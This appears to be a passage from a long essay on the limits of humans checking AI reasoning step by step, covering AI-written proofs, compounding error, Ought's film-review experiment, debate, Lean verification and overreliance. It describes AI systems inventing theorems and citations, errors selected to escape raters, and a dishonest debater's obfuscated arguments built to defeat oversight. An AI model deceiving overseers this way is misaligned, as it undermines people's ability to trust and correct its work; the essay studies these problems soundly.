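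They also applied a stricter standard than an arithmetic check. A statement such as "X follows from Y" counted as wrong if the answer hadn't properly justified Y, and so did any step built on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 42% of the steps were incorrect. As a result, Claude Sonnet 4 produced only four entirely correct solutions out of 72, even though it got more than half of its individual steps right.

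A school arithmetic problem contains every fact needed to solve it, so the undergraduates could work out the answer and compare it with the one on screen. That is a sensible check, but it isn't possible for someone who is using AI because they can't do the task themselves. Zhou and colleagues note that their results mainly concern people who understand the underlying material.

### Experts reading research proofs

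Research mathematics shows how well experts can check reasoning. In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on problems they have solved but not yet published. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, recruited 30 specialists to referee 39 proofs by four AI systems on ten problems. Two or three specialists judged each proof without knowing which system had written it.

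The referees often found that the AI systems proved routine points in great detail but gave little argument for the difficult ones, sometimes saying that a key claim followed from "standard arguments". The systems also cited papers that didn't contain the results attributed to them. A reader who judged these proofs by the care taken over most of their steps would have focused on the routine steps instead of the difficult ones that most needed checking.

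One proof had to show that a random process evolving over time has at most one stable long-run distribution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro correctly proved the easier half, that such a distribution exists. For uniqueness, it cited a known result as if it held at every starting point, although the result allows exceptions. In the proof, this step was labelled the "key point". All three referees recommended rejection, but the editors observed that the error would be "subtle for a non-expert to isolate". A reader who doesn't know exactly what the cited theorem says would see nothing wrong with the line.

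In another case, the same system invented a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to a numbered proposition in a real paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. The remaining deduction was trivial and correct. All three referees recognised that the theorem was invented. A careful outsider could also have caught it by opening the paper, so access to the source can be enough even without expertise, provided that the reader can understand the source and thinks to look.

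Some faults were easier to find. One proof stated two inequalities on its first page that can't both scale correctly when the shapes in the problem grow. Checking this is a quick test that specialists apply by habit. In another proof, the referees found no mistakes until the last part, where an unjustified claim completed the argument.

Referees also had difficulty with correct proofs. A proof about mathematical lattices satisfied all three referees, but one warned that its technical arguments were so interwoven and unmotivated that it was hard to check line by line. The steps of another proof, on computability, were so pedantic that referees struggled to follow the train of thought. Breaking an argument into small steps doesn't automatically make it easier to check, because the reader also needs to know what each step is for.

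These results show that specialists can find subtle errors in AI-written proofs and often agree about them. They don't give a detection rate, because nobody planted the errors and there is no independent list of them. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which turned some of the referee reports into a test for AI checkers, counts 24 distinct errors in 13 flawed proofs. The count includes only errors that at least one referee found.

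The conditions were also unusually good. The referees specialised in the problem's field and met in person, and some of their reports compare a submission with the author's solution. Each submission was at most 12 pages long. Few people who supervise an agent have that much knowledge, help or time.

Newer systems produce fewer obvious failures, so referees increasingly have to look for a flaw in work that is mostly right. In First Proof's third batch, released in October 2026, the best system passed nine of ten problems and GPT-6 Astra passed seven, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). A solution could pass with minor, easily corrected errors. The problems and the scoring had changed since the second batch, so the results don't measure progress directly.

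### Missing steps and unfinished checks

A missing step is harder to score than a wrong one because there is no line to mark as wrong. Zhou and colleagues included missing steps among their nine error types, whereas Lim and colleagues planted only wrong calculations and wrong premises. Gaps are common in research proofs, and many are harmless because an expert can fill them. The reader has to decide whether the author left out something routine or something that isn't true.

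The reviews of ten mathematical results that OpenAI announced in August 2026 show how difficult that decision can be. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of these results and sorted the reviewers' findings into four kinds:

- a confirmed error, such as a false statement or an invalid inference;
- an unresolved gap, where a necessary step lacks enough justification;
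- an omission in the writing, which a reader can fill without changing the claim;
- an incomplete check, where the reviewer didn't go deep enough to judge.

None of the 18 assessments ended with a confirmed error in a main result, but the reviewers had not verified everything. One recalculated an important constant and got the same value, but said they had not re-derived all the estimates behind the result. Two reviewers of another proof reported no mistakes. One asked for minor revisions, while the other asked for major revisions because several steps were too compressed to check independently.

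An approve-or-reject button doesn't let people record that last judgment. Lim and colleagues counted "I cannot determine" as a detected error if the trace was faulty and a false alarm if it was sound. Sienicki and Sienicki treat it as a separate outcome, which is more informative for someone deciding whether to rely on the work. The pump buyer who doesn't know the exchange rate should be able to leave step three unapproved without claiming it is wrong.

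Their audit also records a false alarm by an expert reviewer. A proof about quantum information included an important condition on the probability of failure, with failure marked by a bar over a symbol. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the condition appeared to be about the probability of success. The reviewer's objection was reasonable for the altered formula, which even had a counterexample, but it didn't apply to the formula in the proof. The reviewer withdrew it after looking at the typeset page. A reader of an agent's trace can make the same mistake if the interface converts or shortens what the agent wrote.

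The audit isn't an independent measure of how well experts check proofs. Its authors took part in the project that produced the reviews, some reviewers may have used AI, and the reviews vary greatly in depth. Other evidence suggests that serious errors can go unnoticed in a review. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI checker found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, and that the company's internal review had missed all of these mistakes. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions still held after they were corrected.

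In those eleven cases, the experts could recognise the faulty step once something drew their attention to it, but finding it among hundreds of sound steps was harder. Experiments with four-step solutions barely test people's ability to find a faulty step, because a reader can give every step full attention.

Errors also become rarer as systems improve. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI that writes 100 research papers a day, and argues that a mathematician would spend nearly all their time confirming correct work and might still miss the one subtly flawed paper. Suppose one paper in 100 is wrong, and a reader catches 90% of flawed papers and wrongly objects to 5% of sound ones. About 85% of the papers they object to would be sound. A reader whose objections keep turning out to be mistaken has a reason to stop objecting, even though they are good at recognising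 errors.

### Errors that survive a model's training

A model's own errors also differ from planted ones because training on people's approval tends to leave the errors that raters miss. When researchers plant errors in a solution, they don't first check which ones readers would miss.

The best evidence on how selection affects people's ability to detect errors is still the programming experiment by Wen's team, in which reviewers missed nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. But the reviewers judged whole programs, and nobody has yet run the equivalent experiment on numbered steps.

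Researchers could make planted errors more realistic by showing many candidates to one group of readers, then testing a second group on those that most of the first group missed. They could also collect a model's natural mistakes before and after training on approval, as Wen's team did, and have people mark the first faulty step in each. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification (2026)* takes a small step in this direction for AI checkers, with 21 research proofs that experts have sorted into valid and invalid. Its flawed proofs make incorrect mathematics look rigorous, and a person checking the steps would also have to see through that.

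## Whether a chain of acceptable steps guarantees the conclusion

The third premise of step-by-step checking is that if a reviewer can recognise every faulty step and finds none in a trace, the conclusion must be right. This can hold in mathematics. But in most of the work people give to agents, small doubts about individual steps add up, and a trace may contain only correct steps but omit an important one.

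### Deduction and everyday reasoning

In a strict deduction, each line is either an assumption or something that must be true if the earlier lines are. So if the assumptions are true, every later line is true, including the conclusion, however long the deduction is. For example, someone who accepts that Supplier B charges $104,000 and that a dollar is worth €0.92 can't reasonably deny that Supplier B charges €95,680.

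Few steps in an agent's trace are as tight as this. A sensible buyer would believe "the spreadsheet holds the current rate" or "these quotes are still open" without proof, and would usually be right. Such steps support what comes after them but don't guarantee it, and even when each step supports the next, the first may not support the last. Suppose the company is a dairy, most of its pumps came from Supplier A, and most of Supplier A's pumps end up in breweries. It doesn't follow that most of the company's pumps are in a brewery.

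New information also affects the two kinds of reasoning differently. Nothing the buyer learns later can change what follows from a price of $104,000 and a rate of €0.92. But if the buyer learns that Supplier A's quote has expired, that would overturn the recommendation to buy from A, even though none of the steps was wrong. Anyone reviewing everyday reasoning therefore has to look for missing information as well as check the listed steps.

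### How small doubts add up

If an argument has *n* steps, and each independently has a chance *p* of being right, the chance that all of them are right is *p*ⁿ.

| Number of steps | All right, if each step is 99% likely | All right, if each step is 99.9% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% |

A reader who is 99% sure of a step will normally approve it. After fifty such approvals, the chance that all fifty steps are right is only about 60%. To be 90% sure of all fifty, the reader would need to be about 99.8% sure of each. Few people can tell 99% confidence from 99.8%, and an approve button gives them no way to record the difference.

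Errors in different steps are rarely independent. If an agent takes ten figures from one outdated spreadsheet, they will tend to be wrong together. However the errors are related, the chance that at least one step is wrong is at most the sum of each step's chance of being wrong. For fifty steps with a 1% chance of error each, that sum is 50%, so the chance that all fifty are right is between 50% and 99%, depending on how often the errors occur together.

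A wrong step also does more damage in some arguments than in others. The figures above matter most for a chain, where the conclusion needs every step, so adding steps makes it less secure. Other arguments are more like a bundle, where any one of several unrelated pieces of evidence is enough to establish the conclusion, so adding more makes it more secure. With three such pieces, each 80% likely to be reliable, there is a 99.2% chance that at least one is. Either kind of argument can be written as a numbered list, so readers can't tell from a trace's layout which kind they have.

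People may also be tempted to check only a sample of the steps in a long argument. Suppose a chain of 200 steps contains a single fatal flaw, and a reviewer examines ten steps at random. They have a 5% chance of finding the flaw, or less if they might fail to recognise it. For a 95% chance, they would have to check at least 190 steps. If a reviewer instead starts out thinking the chain is equally likely to have one flaw or none, and finds no flaw in ten random steps, they should still put the chance of a flaw at nearly 49%.

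Sampling works much better when a few wrong steps can't overturn the conclusion. If it takes at least 20 wrong steps out of 200 to overturn it, ten random checks have about a 66% chance of finding a wrong step whenever there are enough to do so.

### Ought's film-review experiment

In 2020, Ought tested whether people could judge an argument correctly when each of them saw only one step. The arguments concerned film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a "root claim" about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. The expert then built a case for the claim, even if it was false, and a second expert added quotations from the review to undermine each step.

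Each case, or claim tree, came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the root claim rested on several subclaims, each with its own quotations. Some depth-2 judges saw a single subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the root claim and the subclaims, and estimated how likely the root claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. None of them saw the rest of the tree.

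Ought used a weakest-link rule to combine the answers: a root claim counted as true only if every step in its tree passed. At least four people judged each step. To decide whether it passed, the researchers chose a percentile of those judgments, from the most sceptical to the most trusting, and a threshold it had to meet. For example, if four judges gave a step 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile was 17.5%, so the step failed at any threshold above that.

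The main analysis covered 49 trees, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones. At depth 2 they contained 207 steps, an average of 4.2 per tree. With the settings that suited each depth best, the results were:

| | Depth 0: claim only | Depth 1: quotations | Depth 2: subclaims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| True claims rejected | 23 of 25 | 16 of 25 | 14 of 24 |
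| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

(The counts for the first two depths add up to 51 trees, the number originally built, although the text gives 49.)

Judges at depth 2 accepted very few false claims, which was the priority, but they also rejected more than half of the true ones. Rejecting every claim unread would have scored 51%. Without evidence, judges' median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, so any improvement at the other depths had to come from the evidence. Ought could not establish that depth 2 was better than depth 1.

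The accuracy figures are also flattering, because the researchers chose the settings after collecting the judgments. For each depth, they looked for the combination that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. At depth 2, this meant using nearly the lowest judgment of each step and failing the step if it fell below 23%. In effect, one very sceptical judge could sink a whole tree. Other reasonable settings gave quite different results on the same judgments:

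| Judgment used for each step | Needed to pass | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| Median | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

The results were this sensitive because judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe the claims, with an average estimate above 50% for most steps even when the claim was false. Someone using this method on new arguments wouldn't know the right settings beforehand, and could easily end up with the 55% in the last row.

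The weakest-link rule can accept a chain that probably contains a false step. For example, four steps that judges consider 80% likely would each pass a 50% threshold, but if the steps are independent and the claim needs all of them, the chance that they all hold is only 41%. Because the rule tests only the weakest step, it doesn't account for doubt that accumulates across steps. Raising the threshold helps, but it also makes sound trees more likely to be rejected, especially longer ones.

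### When the evidence is missing

Ought looked at individual trees to find out why false claims passed. Using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, nine false claims passed. In eight of them, judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing.

One of these claims said that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached a global audience although China had banned the film. Four subclaims supported it:

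1. The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about how to interpret Chinese history.
2. The reviewer emphasises the film's criticism of Chinese Communism.
3. The reviewer describes the politically charged reception of the film.
4. The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

None of the four steps shows that the reviewer was pleased to see the film's political message spread, although together they seem more than enough to show it. The film has a political message, the reviewer dwells on it, and the reviewer is pleased that the film is spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history.

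The second expert knew this but couldn't get it across, because rebuttals had to be quotations from the review and no reviewer writes "I am not glad about the political statement in particular." It is generally easier to quote what is in a text than to show that something is missing from it. Ought suggested letting the second expert write explanations as well and making the steps simpler, but had not tried either.

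Strictly speaking, this tree did contain a faulty step. The people who judged the top of the tree had to say whether the four subclaims, if true, made the root claim likely. They said yes when they should have said no. A protocol can therefore partly rescue the third premise by adding a step to check whether the listed reasons are enough. The omission then becomes a bad inference that a reader might catch. The error is hard to recognise, though, because every sentence on the screen may be true, and the reader has to notice a difference between the claim and what the reasons support.

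In another tree, the missing evidence was elsewhere in the review. The false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and it was supported by quotations in which the reviewer called the characters "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". On those quotations alone, the claim looks more likely than not. But the reviewer also mentions that one of the characters is a college graduate, and meant "kids" as an insult to immature adults. Judges who saw a single step could not know this, and the second expert struggled to fit the scattered context into a short quotation. Reading steps in isolation stops a persuasive story from swaying the reader, but it also removes the context that would have exposed this error.

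People leave out steps in mathematics too. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps undergraduates check written proofs by translating them for Lean, a program that verifies mathematical reasoning. When every step is correct but the argument is incomplete, the tool shows a separate type of message at the end of the proof rather than beside a line. A marker who checked such a proof line by line would find nothing to correct, but should not accept it.

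*Debate update*, a 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano, describes a related problem in experiments on debate, a protocol in which two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge. People played the part of the AIs. A dishonest debater could make several correct claims that were misleading together, and the honest debater, who had to pick one claim to challenge, had no false claim to pick. The researchers responded by adding a question to every round about which answer the claims supported, so that the honest debater could challenge their overall implication.

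### Flaws that nobody can locate

Debate was supposed to make long arguments easier to judge. If one side's case contains a mistake, the other side points to it and the judge looks only at that part. This works only if the opponent knows where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal flaw that was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was false. They called this the obfuscated argument problem.

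Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number that is the product of two very large primes. Finding the primes is far beyond what a debater could compute, but showing that they exist is easy because some tests can prove that a number has factors without finding any. One such test uses the fact that dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by *n* leaves a remainder of 1 whenever *n* is an odd prime. For 15, dividing 2¹⁴ = 16,384 by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, which proves that 15 isn't prime without finding its factors, 3 and 5.

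Now suppose the two sides debate whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest side runs a test of this kind and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest side names some number X and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.
3. Therefore it has none.

The honest debater knows from the test that claim 1 or claim 2 must be false, but can't say which. Anyone who could always tell could factor the number by asking again with a different X, halving the range each time, and reaching the smaller factor after about a thousand rounds. Cross-examining the dishonest debater doesn't help, because that debater doesn't know where the factors are either.

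If the judge asks for more detail, the argument is broken into narrower claims, each that some small range contains no factor. Nearly all of these claims are true, so a judge who checks a few will almost certainly find them correct, as with the ten random steps out of 200.

The honest side's argument can look much the same to the judge. The dishonest debater can say that some step in the proof that the test is reliable must be wrong, without knowing which. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, a debater who says it is sound, and an opponent who insists it contains a mistake but can't say where. Almost every step the judge checks in the dishonest argument will be right, as every step in the honest one will be.

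Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge could probably get this case right. Finding a mistake in a fairly short proof is much easier than factoring an enormous number, so a failed search for a mistake is stronger evidence than a failed search for factors. Their main concern was the physics questions in their debates, about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They could find no feature that distinguished the dishonest arguments on these questions from the honest ones. Both kinds were long and would fail if any of their many steps failed. Honest argument trees already had around 30 parts with less than half of the argument written out, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a part to side with the honest debater.

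A dishonest argument doesn't reflect how its author reached the answer, but this doesn't distinguish it from many honest arguments. Experts often know an answer through intuition built up over many cases, and have to construct a different argument for a layperson. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident far more often than they can write out an argument that justifies that confidence and whose every step a layperson can check. A rule that accepted only conclusions backed by such an argument would therefore reject a lot of good advice.

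The evidence for all this is thin. Barnes told Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP that the team had come up with and examined a number of these arguments, but had not "robustly experimentally shown" that people could produce them reliably. She still thought the problem made debate significantly less powerful than the team had hoped. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats the problem as the main way its debate protocol could give a wrong result, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a protocol designed to cope with it.

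Without debaters, the length of a trace limits how far a person can trust it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters can't be relied on to find the flaws, an argument deserves trust only if random checking would be enough. The argument must be either short enough that a search would find a single flaw, or robust enough that it is right unless it has many flaws. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

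### Proofs that a program checks

The third premise holds most fully when a program checks every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, the theorem and the proof are both written in a formal language, and a component called the kernel tests whether each step follows from what came before. If a step is missing, the proof doesn't reach the theorem, and Lean won't accept it as complete.

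Length matters much less when a kernel checks the proof. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic announced in September 2026 has 13 million lines, which AI wrote in 11 days. A human reader who misjudged one line in a million would make about 13 mistakes. The kernel applies the same rules to every line. It can have bugs, and Lean has had one that affected the soundness of its checking, but a bug is a single fault that programmers can find and fix, whereas a tired reader can make a mistake on any line.

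A recent example is the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. It concerns how many times a computer has to look at its input, a long string of zeros and ones, to answer a yes-or-no question. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the startup's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found a complete proof on the third day of a run. Lean accepted the proof. The system then improved the result twice, and Lean accepted the final version too.

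After *T* looks at the input, a quantum computer's probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2*T*, with values between 0 and 1. The conjecture is that if such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit has an appreciable influence on it, however many bits there are. If so, an ordinary computer could read that bit, then the most influential remaining bit, and so on until the polynomial hardly varies. This would let it predict the quantum computer's answer for most inputs without needing exponentially more looks.

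The physicist's and programmer's intuition that the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture was true had not settled it, and a proof on paper might not have either. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls an attempted proof that he wrote about in 2019 and that turned out to be wrong. He did not yet understand the new proof when he announced that he believed it. He gave two reasons: the proof had a Lean certificate, and human experts had gone over it and understood it. If only people had checked the steps, he would have had to follow the argument himself or trust someone who had. The certificate gave him separate grounds for believing the proof.

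### What people still have to check

Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. In *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, Swayne (2026) reports that PSI's work covers both the main theorem and a formal version of the original conjecture. Someone has to read those statements, along with the definitions of terms such as "influence", and compare them with what Aaronson and Ambainis asked.

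PSI's own explanation shows why this takes care, because it defines the influence of a bit in two different ways. The text describes influence as the average change in the polynomial's value when the bit flips, but a worked example squares each change before averaging. The example uses *f* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃, where each *x* is 0 or 1. Flipping bit 3 always changes the value by 0.1. Flipping bit 1 changes it by 0.2, but only when bit 2 is 1, which is half the time, so the average is also 0.1. The two bits therefore have equal influence under the first definition, but under the second, bit 1 scores 0.02 and bit 3 scores 0.01.

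Lean would check a proof about either definition without flagging the choice. Here the choice is harmless. No flip can change the value by more than 1, so the average squared change is at most the average change and at least the square of the average change. The conjecture only requires some fixed power, so it is true under both definitions or neither. But showing this took an argument about what the statement means, and that argument is needed even if the proof compiles.

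A much smaller slip can do more damage. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. Lean would reject any proof of it, which protects against this mistake, but there is no such protection when a misstatement makes the theorem easier to prove.

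The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists checks for people who announce a result. The code has to compile, the file with the main theorem has to be part of what compiles, and the proof may rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check exposes gaps, because Lean lets authors skip a proof with the command "sorry" and records that they did so. A Lean expert also has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim, because anyone can name a complicated formula "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it, even if it doesn't state the Riemann hypothesis.

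Sometimes the mismatch is easy to see. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of those doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem from 1960, but the theorem at the head of its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the paper, but a reader who saw the two together might easily assume that the code covered the main theorem.

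Other statements are almost too long to check. An AI system built by the company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. Understanding the statement alone requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post says that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions that matter, and that the best evidence for the statement was that the system had managed to prove it. Reading the definitions is still far less work than reading the proof, but it is the same kind of work as step-by-step review and carries the same risk of missing something.

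A certificate may also be for a different argument from the one the reader sees. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The written proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. ChatGPT found the right factors, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², and returned a correct Lean proof. Lean had therefore checked the theorem but not the written proof, which still contained the mistake.

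Bastounis and colleagues found milder mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper requires control of four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and proves its result differently. They say that Lean's approval is no evidence about the written proof's intermediate steps, though they don't claim that the proof is wrong. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose, as a faithful translation must, is in general harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers the worst possible texts, so we can infer little from it about how often an ordinary paper gets mistranslated.

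A reader who needs only the theorem can ignore such a mismatch, since a correct proof by another route is just as good. But if someone is checking the written reasoning or wants to reuse a step from it, a silent repair hides the errors they need to see. For this reason, Guo and colleagues designed their student tool to translate each step as the student wrote it, including any mistakes. The tool then translates its Lean version back into ordinary language and shows it beside the original, so the student can see how the software interpreted each step.

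People can also conclude too much from a correctly stated theorem. The Aaronson-Ambainis result limits how often a computer has to read its input, not how long the computation takes, and it applies to yes-or-no questions about random inputs. Aaronson complains that a computer scientist told his 137,000 followers that the result meant the end of "the dream of quantum supremacy". The result doesn't affect the best-known quantum algorithm, which factors large numbers by exploiting a repeating pattern, because a random input has no such pattern.

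Researchers have begun to use formal checking outside mathematics, for tax, law and medicine, where written rules can sometimes take the place of axioms. The facts still have to come from outside the proof. Given the three quotes, the freight costs and a rate of €0.85 to the dollar, Lean could verify that Supplier B's total of €92,400 is the lowest, but it could not detect that the spreadsheet is a year old.

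## Whether inspecting the reasoning makes people more critical or more trusting

The fourth premise of step-by-step checking is that a reviewer who can recognise a faulty step will look for it and let it change their verdict. Researchers usually attribute overreliance, the acceptance of wrong outputs, to one of two biases. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. It might lead the pump buyer to skip the trace because the agent is usually right. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to look for, favour and remember information that fits what one already believes. It might lead a buyer who has already read "Supplier B is the cheapest" to take every line of the trace as support for it.

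Expertise reduces overreliance but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly. Nobody rated these mammograms without suggestions, so correct suggestions may have raised the 80% and 82% figures.

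Those radiologists saw a rating with no explanation. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 2023 study that did include explanations. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues had 457 American clinicians assess cases of acute respiratory failure. Systematically biased AI predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from its unaided level. Showing them which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to restore it.

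### When checking is worth the effort

Overreliance doesn't have to come from a bias. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people choose whether to engage with an AI's explanation by weighing the effort against what they expect to gain. In a simple version of this idea, let *w* and *d* again be the chance of an error and the chance of catching it, and let *L* be the loss that catching it would prevent. Checking is then worthwhile if

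cost of checking < *w* × *d* × *L*.

Suppose the pump buyer values their time at €1 a minute and would lose €2,180 by choosing the wrong supplier. If they think there is a 10% chance that the agent is wrong and a 70% chance that they would notice, it makes sense to spend up to two and a half hours checking. If they think they would notice only 20% of the time, the limit drops to 44 minutes. If they also lower their estimate of the chance of error to 1% because the trace looks careful, the limit is about four minutes.

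An explanation can therefore make checking easier or more effective, for example by putting "$104,000 = €88,400" next to the day's exchange rate. But it can also just make the output look reliable, which lowers the reader's estimate of *w* and gives them less reason to check. The highlighted X-rays may have failed because they didn't make checking any easier. A clinician who knew which areas the model had used still had to make the diagnosis to find out whether the model was right.

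Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments, in which 731 people worked with a simulated AI to solve mazes. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake. The researchers suggested that explanations in earlier studies had often failed to reduce overreliance because they hadn't made the AI's answer much easier to verify. Mazes suit this kind of help unusually well because anyone can follow a marked route and see whether it reaches the exit.

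Agents rarely make checking that easy. Guidelines and interface messages include instructions to "audit", "review" and "double-check" an agent's output, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that the tools people need to do this effectively barely exist. The person who checks may also bear little of the loss from a mistake. For example, an employee who has to approve 40 reports a day does all the work of reading each trace, while most of the losses fall on the company.

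The account also predicts that people will check less as agents improve, because *w* falls. Persuasive errors lower *d*, which further reduces the value of checking. A reviewer can therefore have good reasons to skip the trace, even though the remaining errors may be the ones that training on approval has made hardest to spot. But the account doesn't explain what happens when people spend a long time studying the trace and still accept a wrong answer.

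### Research that left people more confident

One early result suggested that people could supervise a model just by talking to it. In Anthropic's 2022 work on scalable oversight, people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than people working without it or the model alone. Participants said they cross-examined the model and asked it for specific information.

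Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, went back to the transcripts and suggested the less impressive explanation that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model.

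A person who answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest could score higher than either would alone. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 100 questions with four options each. The model gets 70 right, and the person knows the answers to 30, of which the model gets 21 right. Alone, the person would score about 48 by guessing on the questions they don't know. By copying the model on those questions instead, they score 79, but they also accept all 21 of the mistakes the model makes there. As models improve, fewer of their mistakes will be about things the user already knows, so this strategy will catch fewer of them.

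The transcripts don't prove that participants did this, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. On the other task, QuALITY, conversation length was not significantly related to accuracy. But participants had only five minutes and couldn't read the whole story, so they would rarely have known an answer without help.

In the first of their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people use GPT-3.5 to answer difficult two-option questions. The model alone got 75% right, while people who chatted with it got 69%. Those who also saw arguments for both answers got 73%, which wasn't significantly different from the model's score.

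The main experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 British-based freelancers answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they:

1. estimated the probability that each of the two options was right;
2. read GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time";
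3. revised their estimate;
4. researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using generative AI;
5. gave a final estimate.

Half of the participants also received six research questions from GPT-4, meant to help them evaluate its answer. That group got 73% right, and the other group 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so participants, who each spent around 16 hours on research, did no better on average than if they had agreed with GPT-4 every time.

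Participants' research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong, so the research helped them somewhat in telling good answers from bad ones. But they often treated finding no contradicting evidence as a reason to believe the answer. One participant looked up a medical condition, found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", and wrongly concluded that the AI must be right.

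It is reasonable to be somewhat more confident in an answer after a search finds no problem with it. Suppose 75% of answers are right, and a search turns up contradicting evidence for 20% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the answer is right rises from 75% to 78%. The increase is small because the search would have missed most errors. Someone who doesn't know the law of evidence has little idea how many errors their search would miss, so they can't tell how much a clean result should raise their confidence.

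Confirming parts of an answer can also mislead people. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. In the pump comparison, the buyer could confirm that Supplier B charges $104,000, that freight and duty come to €4,000 and that the pumps meet the specification, all without checking the exchange rate.

Many of the research questions that GPT-4 suggested to make checking easier weren't useful. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions would help a non-expert towards the right answer, rising to just 55% for those it had marked as high priority. In the first of two waves of participants, people with these suggestions did significantly worse than those without them. There was no such difference in the second wave or in the combined results.

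Both groups saw GPT-4's answer before doing their research. Because no group researched the questions independently, the experiment can't show how much of the problem came from confirmation bias and how much came from the questions being hard for non-experts. Recchia and colleagues also say their negative result applies only to the simple methods they tested.

### What visible reasoning does to trust

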